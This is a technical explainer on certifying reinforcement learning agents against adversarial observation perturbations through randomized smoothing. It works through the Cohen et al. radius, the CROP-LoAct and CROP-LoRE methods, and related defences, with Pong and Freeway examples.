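# Randomized smoothing of reinforcement learning policies against observation perturbations

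## How observations are attacked and how Gaussian noise gives a guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Many agents rely on neural networks that take in raw observations, such as the pixels of a video game or the readings of a sensor, and small malicious changes to those observations can make them fail. Randomized smoothing defends against such changes by adding Gaussian noise to whatever the agent observes. It then uses the noisy agent's behaviour to derive a certificate, which is a guarantee proved to hold, with a stated statistical confidence, for every attack up to a given size.

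Researchers certify an agent's individual actions or its return, which is the total reward it collects in one episode. A certificate on an action guarantees that no attack within the permitted size changes what the agent does at a given step. A certificate on the return guarantees that no such attack pushes the return below a stated level. An attack may change the agent's action at some steps and still leave the return high, so a guarantee on the return can hold even when a guarantee on every action does not.

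The demand for proofs grew out of a run of failures in image classification. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences without proofs that a leading conference had accepted that year. Standard attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient of the network's error. Seven of the nine defences made that gradient useless to the attacker but did not remove the harmful changes. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way through, whereas a defender has to show that none exists. Tests against known attacks cannot show this, however many are run.

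Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, note that adaptive attacks followed empirical defences in reinforcement learning too, and they want certification to end this cycle of attacks and defences. Agents that already use smoothing can also look safer than they are. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, tested a smoothed agent on the Atari game Freeway. It scored 34.0 without an attack and 32.0 under projected gradient descent, the standard attack that improves a perturbation in small steps. When they rebuilt the attack to account for the smoothing noise, the score fell to 6.6.

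### The agent and its game

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the environment is in some state s_t, the agent picks an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s_t and a_t. A policy π is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The horizon H is the number of steps in an episode. Some versions of the return multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The main Atari experiments on smoothing set γ = 1, so the return is the sum of the rewards.

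The example here is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle, gaining a point when the opponent misses and losing one when it misses. A game ends when either side has 21 points. The state consists of the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, but the agent receives only images. It usually gets the last four frames, since a single frame does not show where the ball is heading. Software shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels and scales their brightness to between 0 and 1, so an observation of four frames is a list of 28,224 numbers.

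How does the agent turn such a list into a move? Much of the work on certification concerns agents that learn a Q-function. The value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible from then on. If the ball is dropping towards the lower edge of the screen, "down" has a higher Q-value than "up". A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that approximates these values, with one output for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest output:

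π(s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

This "greedy" rule makes the agent vulnerable to small changes in its input. When two outputs are close, such a change can reverse their order and make the agent move the other way. That may do no harm while the ball is far away, but it can lose the agent the point if it happens just before the ball reaches the paddle.

### Attacks and their budgets

Huang, Papernot and colleagues gave an early demonstration of these attacks in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017). They trained agents on Pong and three other Atari games, using DQN and two other learning algorithms, then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction does the most harm. In many cases, a shift of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot record a shift that small, because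 its brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. In one Pong scene, an attack that could change a few pixels strongly drew a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one network also harmed others trained separately, so the attacker did not need access to the target network. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), written independently at the same time, reports the same weakness.

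All of these are observation perturbations, which change what the agent observes but not the true state. The real ball keeps its course, and the perturbation does damage only by causing the agent to make bad moves. The certificates mostly measure a perturbation by its ℓ2 length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A shift of 0.001 in each of 28,224 numbers has length 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168.

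Over a whole episode the attacker adds a perturbation δ_t at every step t, and there are two ways to limit the total. The per-step budget ε caps each perturbation separately:

‖δ_t‖₂ ≤ ε for every t

The episode budget B caps all of them together, as if someone had joined them end to end into one long vector:

√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … + ‖δ_H‖₂²) ≤ B

If an attacker uses the full ε at each of H steps, the squared perturbations sum to Hε², so their total length is ε√H. A certificate for the episode budget B = ε√H therefore also covers every attacker with per-step budget ε. A certificate for the per-step budget ε does not cover every attacker with episode budget B, because such an attacker may put the whole budget into one frame, with a perturbation √H times as long as ε. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) uses the episode budget for this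 reason, since a clever attacker of a Pong agent would wait until the ball is near the paddle. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the per-step budget instead.

Because the total size of a steady attack grows with the square root of the number of steps, a certificate for B = 0.5 over 500 steps protects against an attack of only 0.5/√500 ≈ 0.022 per step. The attack of Huang and colleagues, repeated on every frame for 500 steps, would need an episode budget of about 3.8.

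Attacks differ in size and in what the adversary knows when it chooses the perturbations. An oblivious adversary fixes them all before the episode begins. An adaptive adversary chooses each one after seeing the earlier states, noisy observations and actions, so it can exploit the noise that the agent has already drawn. The proof for a single image does not cover this case.

### The guarantee for a single image

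That proof comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They turn any classifier f, a function that assigns a class to each input x, into a smoothed classifier g. The smoothed classifier assigns x the class that f assigns most often to the noisy copies x + η, where η is Gaussian noise whose standard deviation in every coordinate is σ, the noise level.

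Let f assign the winning class to a noisy copy with probability p_A, and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the output of g. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which turns a probability back into a number of standard deviations. R is the certified radius. It grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class.

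The argument is simplest with two classes, A and B. Noisy copies of the clean input x form a round cloud around it, and f classifies a share p of them as A. An attacker who adds δ to x moves the whole cloud by δ. Only p is known about f, so to bound how far the share of A can fall, the proof has to allow for the worst f consistent with p.

Suppose an opponent can choose any f, provided that the region where f answers A holds a share p of the clean cloud. The most harmful choice makes that region's share of the shifted cloud as small as possible. To build this region, the opponent ranks all points by the ratio of their density in the shifted cloud to their density in the clean cloud, then adds them from the lowest ratio upwards until the region holds the share p. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, no other region with the same share of the clean cloud has a smaller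 share of the shifted one.

For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio at a point x′ is

exp( δ·(x′ − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²) )

It depends only on how far x′ lies along the direction of δ. So the worst region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and the problem shrinks to one dimension however many pixels the image has. The boundary sits at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The attack carries the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖₂, and class A keeps a probability of at least

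Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

This bound stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), the certified radius for two classes. With more classes, the attack can also raise the runner-up's probability, at most to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). The lower bound on the top class's probability equals this upper bound when ‖δ‖₂ = R.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for networks of any size and design. The radius is also tight. Any perturbation longer than R defeats some classifier with the same p_A and p_B, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f than these two probabilities. The method also works for functions that don't output classes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general result that smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function under noise. Q-values and returns are bounded once their range is fixed, so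 the method extends from image classifiers to agents.

Larger certified radii require more noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on noisy images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so that the networks would cope with the noise. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier got 67% of the test images right, and 49% right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3.0 took σ = 1.00. Overall accuracy then dropped to 44%, and only 12% of the images were classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 3.0.

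### From samples to a confidence level

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often f returns that class. From this count they compute a lower confidence limit for p_A. They use one minus this limit as an upper bound on p_B, which makes the radius σ times Φ⁻¹ of the limit. If the limit does not exceed one half, they do not certify a radius. They set the error rate α to 0.001, so the chance that the procedure returns a radius that is too large is at most one in a thousand.

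In Pong, the agent's network can be treated as a classifier whose classes are the moves. Suppose the noise level is σ = 0.1, and the network picks "up" on 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies of one observation. The observed share is 0.90, and its lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89. Since Φ⁻¹(0.89) ≈ 1.23, the certified radius is 0.1 × 1.23 = 0.123. If a perturbation of length 0.05 were added to the observation, the network would still pick "up" on at least Φ(1.23 − 0.5) ≈ 77% of noisy copies. At length 0.123 the guaranteed share falls to one half, and beyond that "up" is no longer guaranteed to be the most common choice.

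A guarantee up to length 0.123 covers a change to one pixel of about 31 of the 255 brightness levels, or a change of 0.0007 to each of the 28,224 numbers. The attack of Huang and colleagues has a length of 0.168, so it falls just outside the guarantee. Doubling the noise level to 0.2 would bring the attack inside if the network still picked "up" nine times in ten, but it may not do so under stronger noise.

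The certified radius also depends on the number of samples. With 90 votes out of 100 instead of 9,000 out of 10,000, the observed share is the same, but the lower limit drops to about 0.775 and the radius to about 0.075. Even if all 100,000 copies fall in one class, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and more samples raise this maximum very slowly.

### Two ways to smooth a policy

An agent can use the noise in two ways, and they lead to different certificates. The averaged policy, which Wu and colleagues call "locally smoothed", draws many noisy copies of the current observation, averages the network's Q-values over them, and takes the action with the highest average:

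π̃(s) = argmax_a E[Q(s + Δ, a)], where Δ is Gaussian noise with noise level σ

The averaging cancels most of the randomness, so the agent has a definite action in each state and a certificate can refer to it. Sun and colleagues replace the averages with votes, where each noisy copy counts once, for its top action, as in the worked example. The radius of Cohen and colleagues then applies directly. Unlike the prediction procedure for images, which may abstain when the vote is close, an agent in the middle of a game has to act, and Wu and colleagues let theirs take the leading action whether or not they can certify it.

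The single-draw policy adds one noise sample to each observation and acts on the result:

π′(s) = π(s + Δ)

A policy that adds a single random noise vector to each observation may move up the first time it sees a picture and down the second. Because the action isn't fixed, the certificate covers the return, either as the probability of reaching a given score or as the average score. Wu and colleagues use this form, which they call a "σ-randomized policy", for some of their bounds, and Kumar and colleagues base their whole method on it. Published definitions sometimes mix this form with the one that averages over noise. For example, Li and colleagues define their smoothed policy by a single noise vector, alongside a Q-function averaged over noise.

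The two methods differ greatly in running time. Wu and colleagues average over 10,000 noisy copies of each observation, which takes 2 to 9 seconds per move on their graphics processors. An episode of 500 steps therefore lasts between a quarter of an hour and an hour and a quarter, too slow for a game played in real time. Using fewer copies would be faster, but the sampled average would pick the wrong action more often when two actions score nearly the same. The single-draw policy runs the network once per step, as an undefended agent does. Its extra computation comes earlier, in playing enough noisy episodes to estimate the distribution of returns. Kumar and colleagues played 10,000 for each environment. In a version of Pong that stops after one point, an episode takes roughly 0.4 seconds, so this one-time computation takes a little over an hour.

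Both policies can also play worse than the original agent, because the network has to act on noisy observations even when there is no attack. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), where agents have to find routes without colliding, smoothing at σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%, regardless of the training method. The paper therefore deploys the unsmoothed model, which the certificate does not cover, and reports the certified radius only as a check on how smooth the trained policy is.

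## Certifying single actions: CROP-LoAct on Pong and Freeway

CROP-LoAct, one of three certification methods that Wu and colleagues propose, works on one step of a game at a time. For each observation, it computes a radius within which no perturbation can change the action the averaged policy chooses. The first certificates for single actions came before smoothing and used no noise. Researchers calculated, layer by layer, how much a small change in the input could shift a network's outputs.

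### Bounds computed through the network

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced CARRL, a defence added to a trained deep Q-network. An attacker may have shifted each number in the observation by up to ε, so the true observation lies in a box around the one the agent receives. For every action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value over the whole box. The agent takes the action with the highest lower bound.

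The method finds these bounds by passing intervals through the network. This is difficult at the ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is certain to be positive, or certain to be negative, the interval passes through exactly. If it could be either, the method bounds the unit's output between two parallel lines. For an input between −1 and 3, the lines have a slope of 3/4, and the lower one reaches −0.75, although the unit never outputs less than zero. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and a larger ε leaves more units whose input could be positive or negative.

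Exact bounds would avoid these errors, but finding them is NP-complete and too slow for a robot that must act in real time. With the approximate bounds, CARRL steered a simulated robot past a pedestrian using a network with two layers of 64 units, and each decision took about 20 milliseconds. Lütjens and colleagues also tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. Sensor noise cut the ordinary agent's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL brought it back to 180.

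In the pedestrian task, the reward fell sharply once ε exceeded about 0.1, because the robot ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues think the box had become large enough to contain states far from the training data, where the learned Q-values were wrong, which would make bounds on those values less useful.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a certificate on the cost of a bad choice. Let Q_l and Q_u be the lower and upper bounds over the box. In the true state, the best action can beat the chosen one by at most

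max_a Q_u(a) − Q_l(chosen action)

If the highest upper bound is 0.9 and the chosen action's lower bound is 0.7, the agent loses at most 0.2 in Q-value, even though the true state and the best action are unknown. Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for low-dimensional tasks. They ran it on CartPole, which has 4 numbers per observation, and on a driving simulation, which has 25. Everett and colleagues, however, also demonstrate the method on Atari Pong.

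To get useful bounds on image-based games, researchers changed the training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model the attacked game as a "state-adversarial" Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. Their agent for Atari games, SA-DQN, learns with an extra penalty. For each state s in a training batch, with a* as the network's preferred action, the penalty is

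max( max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

where ŝ ranges over all permitted perturbations of s, and c is a small positive constant. The penalty is positive when some perturbation can lift another action above a*. It stops falling once a* leads by c everywhere in the permitted range.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the inner maximum in two ways. Projected gradient descent searches for a harmful perturbation but may miss the worst one. A convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear functions with linear bounds, much as CARRL does, and gives a limit that no perturbation can exceed. If this limit is zero or below for every other action, the agent's action is certified at that state.

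Each pixel could change by at most 1/255, or one brightness level, which is a limit on the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. In Pong, both versions of SA-DQN kept the perfect score of 21 under attack, but the version trained with the relaxation had certificates for all its actions and the version trained with gradient descent had none. An ordinary DQN had none in any of the four games tested. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists, because the bounds may be too loose for a network that wasn't trained to keep them tight.

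*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds the bounds into the training loss differently. Its method, RADIAL-RL, computes an interval of possible Q-values for each action and penalises overlap between the chosen action's interval and the others. It weights each overlap by the difference in Q-value, so overlap between equally good actions adds no penalty. The table gives the share of actions certified at 1/255.

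| Game | SA-DQN, in Zhang and colleagues | SA-DQN, in Oikarinen and colleagues | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 89.4% |
| Freeway | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 60.2% | 99.4% |

These shares apply only to the stated budget and are a poor guide to performance under larger perturbations. In Pong, SA-DQN had a higher share than RADIAL-DQN, but when Oikarinen and colleagues raised the attack budget to 5/255, SA-DQN's score fell to −19.75 while RADIAL-DQN still scored 21. They also do not call such training a "certified defense", because it cannot provide certificates for data the network has not yet seen, so each new state needs its own calculation.

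According to Zhang and colleagues, the simplest interval bounds take about twice as much computation as running the network once, and their own tighter bounds take about three times as much. The tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. Layer-by-layer bounds therefore involve a trade-off between speed and tightness, which gets harder to manage as networks and perturbations get larger.

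### From Q-values to a certified radius

Smoothing needs only the network's outputs on noisy inputs, so it does not require analyzing the layers. Cohen and colleagues' radius does not apply directly to a Q-network, because it is computed from class probabilities, while a Q-network outputs expected returns on a scale that differs from game to game. Wu and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs.

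They first fix a range from V_min to V_max and clip every output of the network to it. Then they average the clipped outputs over Gaussian noise to get the smoothed value Q̃(s, a), and express it as a fraction of the range:

q(s, a) = (Q̃(s, a) − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)

This fraction lies between 0 and 1, and it is the average of a bounded function under Gaussian noise. The half-space argument for image classifiers applies to any such average. A perturbation δ can lower q(s, a) to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q(s, a)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) at worst, and can raise it to the same expression with a plus sign at most. If the fraction is converted to

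η_a(s) = σΦ⁻¹(q(s, a))

both limits become very simple: η_a changes by at most ‖δ‖₂. Mathematicians call such a function 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than the distance its input has moved.

The certified radius follows in three steps. Let a₁ be the action with the highest smoothed value and a₂ the runner-up, and suppose that δ makes the agent prefer a₂. Then:

η₁(s) − η₁(s + δ) ≤ ‖δ‖₂

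η₂(s + δ) − η₂(s) ≤ ‖δ‖₂

η₁(s + δ) ≤ η₂(s + δ)

Adding the three inequalities cancels the terms at s + δ and leaves η₁(s) − η₂(s) ≤ 2‖δ‖₂. So a perturbation that changes the action must have a length of at least

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where q₁ and q₂ are the fractions for the two actions. The other actions start further behind than a₂, so overtaking a₁ takes them at least as large a perturbation.

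Suppose that "up" has q₁ = 0.60, "down" has q₂ = 0.55, and the noise level is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.60) ≈ 0.253 and Φ⁻¹(0.55) ≈ 0.126, the radius is 0.05 × 0.127 ≈ 0.0064. Wu and colleagues also prove a limit on how steeply Q̃ itself can change, which would certify a radius of only 0.0031 here. The conversion through Φ⁻¹ helps most when the fractions are near 0 and 1. With q₁ = 0.95, q₂ = 0.05 and a noise level of 1.0, it gives a radius of 1.64, compared with 0.56 from the limit on Q̃.

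A radius of 0.0064 is much smaller than the 0.123 of the earlier example, in which the network picked "up" on nine out of ten noisy copies at the same noise level. It is smaller because CROP-LoAct averages Q-values rather than counting votes. The range must cover the values of all states, from nearly lost games to nearly won ones, and two moves in the same state often differ by only a small part of it. Even if "up" came first on every noisy copy, a lead of 5% of the range would give the same small radius. S-DQN, a later method, counts votes instead.

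### Sampling and clipping

Wu and colleagues correct for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent samples can stray from the true mean when every sample lies in a known range. Measured as a fraction of the range, the correction is

Δ = √( ln(1/α) / (2m) )

With m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, Δ is about 0.0122. The certificate uses q₁ − Δ and q₂ + Δ, the least favourable values consistent with the sample. In the example, these are 0.588 and 0.562, which reduces the radius from 0.0064 to about 0.0033.

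If a₁ leads by less than 2Δ, or about 2.4% of the range, the method cannot certify any radius. Halving this threshold takes four times as many samples. The correction also caps the radius at about 2.25σ with 10,000 samples, even if one action is always at the top of the range and all the others are at the bottom.

Each of the two corrected values has at most a 5% chance of failing, so both hold with at least 90% probability. Cohen and colleagues used a much stricter error rate of 0.1% for images. Hoeffding's inequality is usually conservative, so errors are probably rarer than these limits imply.

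Clipping is needed because the true range of a Q-network isn't known in advance. Wu and colleagues estimate it by playing sample episodes and recording the Q-values, but a state outside the sample might produce a value outside that range. Without clipping, such a value would invalidate both the half-space argument and Hoeffding's inequality, which assume the function stays within the range. Clipping keeps it there, so the certificate is sound whatever range they choose. The certificate applies to an agent that acts on the clipped averages, as theirs does.

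A poor estimate of the range reduces the certified radius. If the range in the example were doubled around its midpoint, the fractions would be 0.55 and 0.525. The lead of 0.025 would barely exceed the threshold, leaving a radius below 0.0001. If the range is too narrow, clipping can set the values of several actions to the same limit, which erases the differences between them.

### Results on Freeway and Pong

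Wu and colleagues certified six types of agent on the two games: an ordinary DQN, one trained with Gaussian noise, one trained on attacked frames, the two versions of SA-DQN, and RADIAL-DQN. They tested noise levels from 0.001 to 4.0 and averaged the results over 10 episodes of 500 steps. Certifying one agent at one noise level took 2.5 to 12.5 hours, with 10,000 noisy copies of every observation.

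In Freeway, the agent guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point each time the chicken reaches the other side. The ordinary agent and the two with simpler robust training lost points quickly as the noise grew, and their radii stayed small. Training with noise may have helped so little because the training noise had a standard deviation of only 0.005. The agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL played as well at a noise level of 4.0 as without noise.

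RADIAL-DQN had the largest radii at every noise level up to 1.0. Its radii reached about 1.6 at that level and shrank under stronger noise, while those of both SA-DQN agents kept growing and exceeded 2.0 at a noise level of 4.0. The best noise level depends on the agent because a larger σ increases the factor that multiplies the gap between the top two actions but also narrows that gap. A radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0 requires the smoothed values of the top two actions to be far apart, for instance at about 95% and 5% of the range after the correction.

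These are large radii. Shifting all 28,224 numbers of a four-frame observation by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 0.66, so a radius of 1.6 covers more than twice the shift that SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN trained against. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to Freeway being a more stable game than Pong. Another reason may be that the chicken scores by going up, so an agent can do fairly well while using little of the information in the picture. Noise of 4.0 is four times the range from black to white, and few policies that depend on visual detail would perform well under it.

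Pong does depend on such detail, because the paddle must hit a small ball. Noise levels between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents, and the SA-DQN agent trained with the convex relaxation had the largest radii. Since 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 2.25σ, no radius at these noise levels can exceed 0.07. That is about a tenth of the length of the 1/255 shift, and less than the length of 0.168 that Huang and colleagues' attack has when it changes each pixel by 0.001.

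For attacks spread over the whole screen, the older method therefore gives the stronger certificate in Pong. The network bounds of Zhang and colleagues cover a 1/255 shift of every pixel at every step their agent played. Smoothing does better against concentrated attacks. A radius of 0.07 would cover a change of about 17 brightness levels in one pixel, whereas the network bounds cover only one level. Neither certificate implies the other, because smoothing limits the total length of the perturbation and the network bounds limit the largest change to any pixel.

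In both games, the agents with the largest certified radii after smoothing had been trained against worst-case perturbations. Smoothing can certify any network, but it cannot create a clear gap between action values when the network assigns the actions similar values.

In Pong, the radii rose and fell in a regular cycle, with each rally for a point passing through four stages:

1. The ball starts towards the opponent. The radius is small, since no move by the agent matters much yet.
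2. The opponent returns the ball, and the radius gradually grows as the agent gets into position.
3. The ball flies towards the agent's paddle. The radius climbs steeply, because each move now helps decide whether the agent reaches the ball.
4. The opponent misses the agent's return and the ball leaves the screen. The radius drops, as the picture no longer favours any particular move.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two consecutive rallies that the agent won, in which the curves look much alike. The pattern follows from the formula, since the radius grows with the best action's lead in Q-value. When the choice of move hardly affects the return, the Q-values are close together and the radius is small. This is reassuring because a clever attacker would strike just before the ball reaches the paddle, when the agent is hardest to mislead. But the share of certified steps can understate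 an agent's robustness, since it gives a move made after the ball has gone the same weight as one that saves the point.

### What a certified action guarantees

A certificate from CROP-LoAct guarantees that the agent's action stays the same under attack, but not that the action is good. If the agent moves away from the ball on a clean observation, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake under attack. An agent that always pressed "up" would never change its action, however large the perturbation. The certified action is also the smoothed agent's, which may differ from the one the original network would have chosen.

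Everett and colleagues' bound is more informative here because it limits how much value the chosen action gives up, at least by the network's estimate. CROP-LoAct gives a tiny radius when the top two moves have almost equal value, even though swapping them would do little harm.

An agent under attack sees only the perturbed observation, but it can still use the certificate. If the certified radius around that observation exceeds the per-step budget, the true observation lies inside the radius and leads to the same action. However, the theorem concerns exact averages, while the agent estimates them from new samples at each step. For a perturbation just inside the radius, the top two averages may be almost equal, and sampling error can reverse their order.

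The agent also has to act at steps where it has no certificate. An attack within the budget may or may not be able to change its move at these steps. Everett and colleagues point out that warning the agent of a fragile decision does not give it an alternative.

One changed move can also make later certificates irrelevant. Wu and colleagues compute the radii along an episode without attacks, but a wrong move can take the paddle and ball to positions that episode never reached. Bounding the return therefore requires following the agent into those states too, as their search method CROP-LoRE does.

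## Certifying reward by searching every reachable trajectory: CROP-LoRE

In one case, certificates for single actions are enough to bound the return. Suppose the averaged policy plays an episode without an attack and has a certified radius r_t at every step. Wu and colleagues note that if the per-step budget ε is below the smallest of these radii,

ε < min(r₀, r₁, …, r_{H−1})

an attacker cannot change any action. The first action stays the same, so in an environment without randomness the agent arrives at the same second state. Its action stays the same there too, and so on to the end of the episode. The return under attack then equals the return without one. Zhang and colleagues had drawn the same conclusion for Pong, where their network bounds certified every action of one agent and therefore its score as well.

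With smoothing, the smallest radius in an episode is usually too small to be useful. It limits the whole episode, and Pong has states with small radii in every rally, when the ball flies towards the opponent or has left the screen. If the top two actions at even one step are too close for CROP-LoAct to certify, the smallest radius is zero, even if the agent's move then has no effect on the score.

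Once ε exceeds the smallest radius, the attacker may be able to change an action and send the agent into a state that the clean run never visited. Nobody has computed a radius for that state or any that follow it. Zhang and colleagues noted that the next step would be to try every action the attacker could cause. With n uncertified states and m possible actions in each, there are up to mⁿ trajectories to run, or about a million for twenty states with two actions each. They called this "impractical for typical settings" and did not pursue it.

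### Growing the tree

CROP-LoRE carries out this search but follows only those actions that an attack of the given size could cause. To find them, Wu and colleagues extend the radius formula of CROP-LoAct from the runner-up to every other action. If q₁ is the smoothed value of the best action as a fraction of the range, and q_{k+1} is that of the action ranked k+1, then

r^k = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1}))

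If ε is below r^k, the agent can only take one of its top k actions. The proof is the same as for two actions, with the lower-ranked action in place of the runner-up.

The search starts at ε = 0 and plays the agent's preferred actions to the end of the episode. At each state, it computes a radius for every alternative action and stores the action in a priority queue sorted by radius, along with the state and the reward collected so far. When the first trajectory ends, the search takes the entry with the smallest radius, raises ε to that value, plays the alternative action and continues from the new state. There it follows every action whose radius is within the current ε and adds the others to the queue. The search is depth first, so it plays each trajectory to the end before trying another. The lowest return found so far is the bound for the current ε.

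In an example game of two moves, the agent can go up, stay or go down at each move, and it prefers "up" in every state. The numbers in brackets are the radii of the alternatives.

| First move | Second move | Possible from ε = | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | 0 | 3 |
| stay (0.02) | up | 0.02 | 2 |
| stay (0.02) | stay (0.01) | 0.02 | 1 |
| up | stay (0.04) | 0.04 | 2 |
| down (0.06) | up | 0.06 | 1 |
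| down (0.06) | stay (0.09) | 0.09 | 0 |

The attacker may use the full ε at both steps, so a trajectory becomes possible when ε reaches the largest radius on it. Below 0.02, the agent is guaranteed 3 points. At 0.02, the attacker may be able to make the agent stay on the first move, which leads to a state where a perturbation of only 0.01 can change the second move as well. The guarantee drops straight from 3 to 1, then to 0 when ε reaches 0.09. Using only the smallest radius on the clean run would guarantee 3 points below 0.02 and nothing beyond that.

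The tree changes only when ε reaches one of the radii in the queue. The bound is constant between these critical values, so a finite list of (ε, return) pairs gives the bound for every attack size.

Two standard techniques, pruning and memorization, keep the tree smaller. If no reward is negative, a trajectory that has already collected as much reward as the current bound cannot lower that bound, so the search can prune it. In the example, once the bound is 1, the search can prune any trajectory that has earned a point. Memorization stores earlier results so that the search doesn't repeat the same computation.

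Pruning fails in ordinary Pong because the agent loses a point whenever it misses the ball. Wu and colleagues therefore changed the scoring so that a missed ball counts as zero. Their appendix describes this as a change to Freeway, but Freeway has no ball. The certified return in Pong counts only the points the agent wins, so an agent with a bound of 1 can still lose the game.

Sampling error adds branches to the search. When the sampled values of two actions are too close to certify their order, the algorithm sets the alternative's radius to zero and follows it even at ε = 0. The bound at ε = 0 can therefore be lower than the return without an attack, although Wu and colleagues describe the two as exactly equal.

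An adaptive adversary has no advantage against this method. The radius at a state holds for every perturbation up to that size, regardless of how the attacker chose it or what happened earlier in the game. The agent averages over fresh noise at each step, so the noise from earlier steps does not affect its next action. The attacker can only choose which of the possible actions to cause at each state, and the tree already contains every sequence of such choices. Methods that bound the return without certifying individual steps need a separate proof to cover adaptive adversaries.

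The bound also applies to each game played from the given start, whereas a single game's return can fall far below a bound on the average.

### What the search requires

The search returns to earlier states to try other actions, so it needs an environment that can be reset to those states, but it doesn't need a formula for how the environment works. The environment must also be deterministic, because otherwise each possible outcome of an action would need its own branch. The Atari games meet both conditions, since the random seed set at the start of an episode fixes all later randomness. A robot on a street does not meet them, and a certificate computed in a simulator would apply to the robot only if the simulator matched the street exactly.

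Each certificate covers a single initial state, the root of the tree, so a different initial state requires another search. Zhang and colleagues met the same limit with their network bounds. Even with every action certified in the games they tested, they could not enumerate all the random starts of Pong. They compare this with image classification, where many certified defences guarantee robustness only on a particular test set.

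In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Smoothing one state with 10,000 noisy copies takes 2 to 9 seconds. If two actions are possible at each of 18 consecutive steps and no two paths meet, the search has to smooth 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 states, which takes at least six days. Episodes in these experiments have 200 steps, so the method is practical only when most states allow a single action or when pruning removes most branches.

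Wu and colleagues say that CROP-LoRE does not suit environments with many actions or long horizons. They cut the horizon to 10 steps for CartPole and a driving simulation, because both give rewards at almost every step. CartPole episodes run for up to 200 steps, so the CartPole certificate covers only the first twentieth of a full-length episode. For Pong, they suggest skipping the steps in which the ball is only crossing the screen. They also propose running ordinary attacks during the search, because finding a low return early allows more pruning.

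### How much confidence the certificate carries

Li and colleagues describe the bounds from this search as deterministic, but every radius in the tree rests on sampled averages and could be wrong. Wu and colleagues give the confidence of the whole certificate as

(1 − α)^N

where α is the error rate at one state and N is the largest number of states the search explores at which the attacker can act. The formula treats errors at different states as independent, since the noise samples are. They use α = 0.05 and consider the result meaningful because an attacker can usually perturb only a few steps, which keeps N small.

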